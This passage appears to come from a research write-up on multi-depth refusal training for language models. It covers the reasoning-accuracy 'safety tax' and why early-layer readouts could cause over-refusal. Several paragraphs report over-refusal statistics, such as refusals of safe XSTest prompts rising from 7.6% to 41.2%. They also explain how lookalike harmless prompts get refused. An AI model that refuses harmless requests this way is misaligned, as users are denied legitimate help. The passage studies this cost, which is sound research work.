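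Separate heads are less reliable when the rest of the network is also learning. *One Model, Many Latencies* (2026), a paper on removing noise from speech, found that separate heads hindered learning if they were there from the start. Training one shared head first and then splitting it into copies gave better results.

Freezing the model avoids the harm to ordinary ability, but it also rules out any benefit at full depth, because the readout loss could only produce one by changing the shared weights.

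### What output-only safety training already costs

The safety tax is the ability that a model loses through safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score after the training, or zero if the score does not fall. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training on a dataset of direct refusals cut the average reasoning accuracy of two models by 15.16 and 14.64 points. Training on another safety dataset, SafeChain, reduced reasoning accuracy less but also improved safety less.

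Other abilities can suffer too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and notes that methods for reducing them still leave a small loss.

Much of the loss in ability seems to come from the training data rather than from refusal itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes this loss to safety examples that other models or people wrote, because they differ from what the trained model would write. Rewriting the direct-refusal data to resemble the model's own output raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while keeping the safety gains.

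Over-refusal varies just as widely. Output-only training raised refusals of harmless prompts from 15.0% to 23.6% in Azizi and colleagues' Ouro model. In Coalson and Hong's five models, training on refusals that follow harmful openings raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 7.6% to 41.2%.

The cost of adding depth comes on top of all this. If $A_0$ is a model's accuracy before safety training, $A_{\text{out}}$ its accuracy after output-only training and $A_{\text{multi}}$ its accuracy after training at several depths, then

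$$A_0 - A_{\text{multi}} = (A_0 - A_{\text{out}}) + (A_{\text{out}} - A_{\text{multi}})$$

The first bracket is the ordinary safety tax, and the second is the loss caused by the extra readouts. To measure the second, both runs must use the same refusal data, because changing the data can easily shift scores by more than the few points lost to the readouts. Azizi and colleagues' experiment meets this condition, and the estimated loss is roughly four points on GSM8K, with a large margin of error.

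### Why a refusal loss could behave differently

LayerSkip's loss applies to every token in billions of tokens of varied text, while a refusal loss applies only to a few stock sentences after perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, so it should need far less of a middle layer's capacity. Most of a refusal is also easy to predict. Once the model has written "Sorry, I can't", even an early layer can learn to predict what usually comes next without any information about the request. This suggests that refusal training would harm ordinary ability less than LayerSkip does, at least when the training also includes enough ordinary text to keep other abilities intact.

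The first word of the refusal is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the request is harmful. Suppose layer 4 has nearly the same hidden state for a question about killing a Python process as for one about killing a person. Its readout must then give both questions nearly the same probability of refusal. If a share $a$ of such lookalike prompts in the training data is harmful, the loss is lowest when that probability equals $a$. With equal numbers of each, that probability is one half, and the loss on this choice cannot fall below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the training data contains no harmless prompts, as with LED, the loss is lowest when the layer always predicts refusal.

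Further training can lower this loss only by making the early layers tell the two questions apart sooner. That might help the later layers, which could use the distinction earlier, but it could also displace other information. If the early layers fail to learn the distinction, they pass on a push towards "Sorry" that the later layers have to cancel for every harmless question that resembles a harmful one. When the later layers don't cancel enough of it, the full model over-refuses. Text prediction has no shortcut as one-sided as pushing towards "Sorry", because the right next word varies so much.

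How serious this is probably depends on how early the readouts are. Collu and colleagues' probes misclassified 11–12% of prompts after the first layer, but under 1% at the best layer in the first half of each model. In Azizi and colleagues' experiment, the model trained at random depths refused slightly fewer harmless prompts at full depth than the model trained only at the output. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what would happen at layer 4 of an ordinary model, because even one loop of their model has 24 layers and the training included harmless prompts at every depth.

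Early-exit researchers have often excluded unreliable early layers. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that early layers were frequently confident in wrong answers, and allowed exits only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) excluded the first two or four layers, depending on model size, after exits there produced almost useless text. Refusal training could likewise start its readouts at a depth where a probe can already separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.
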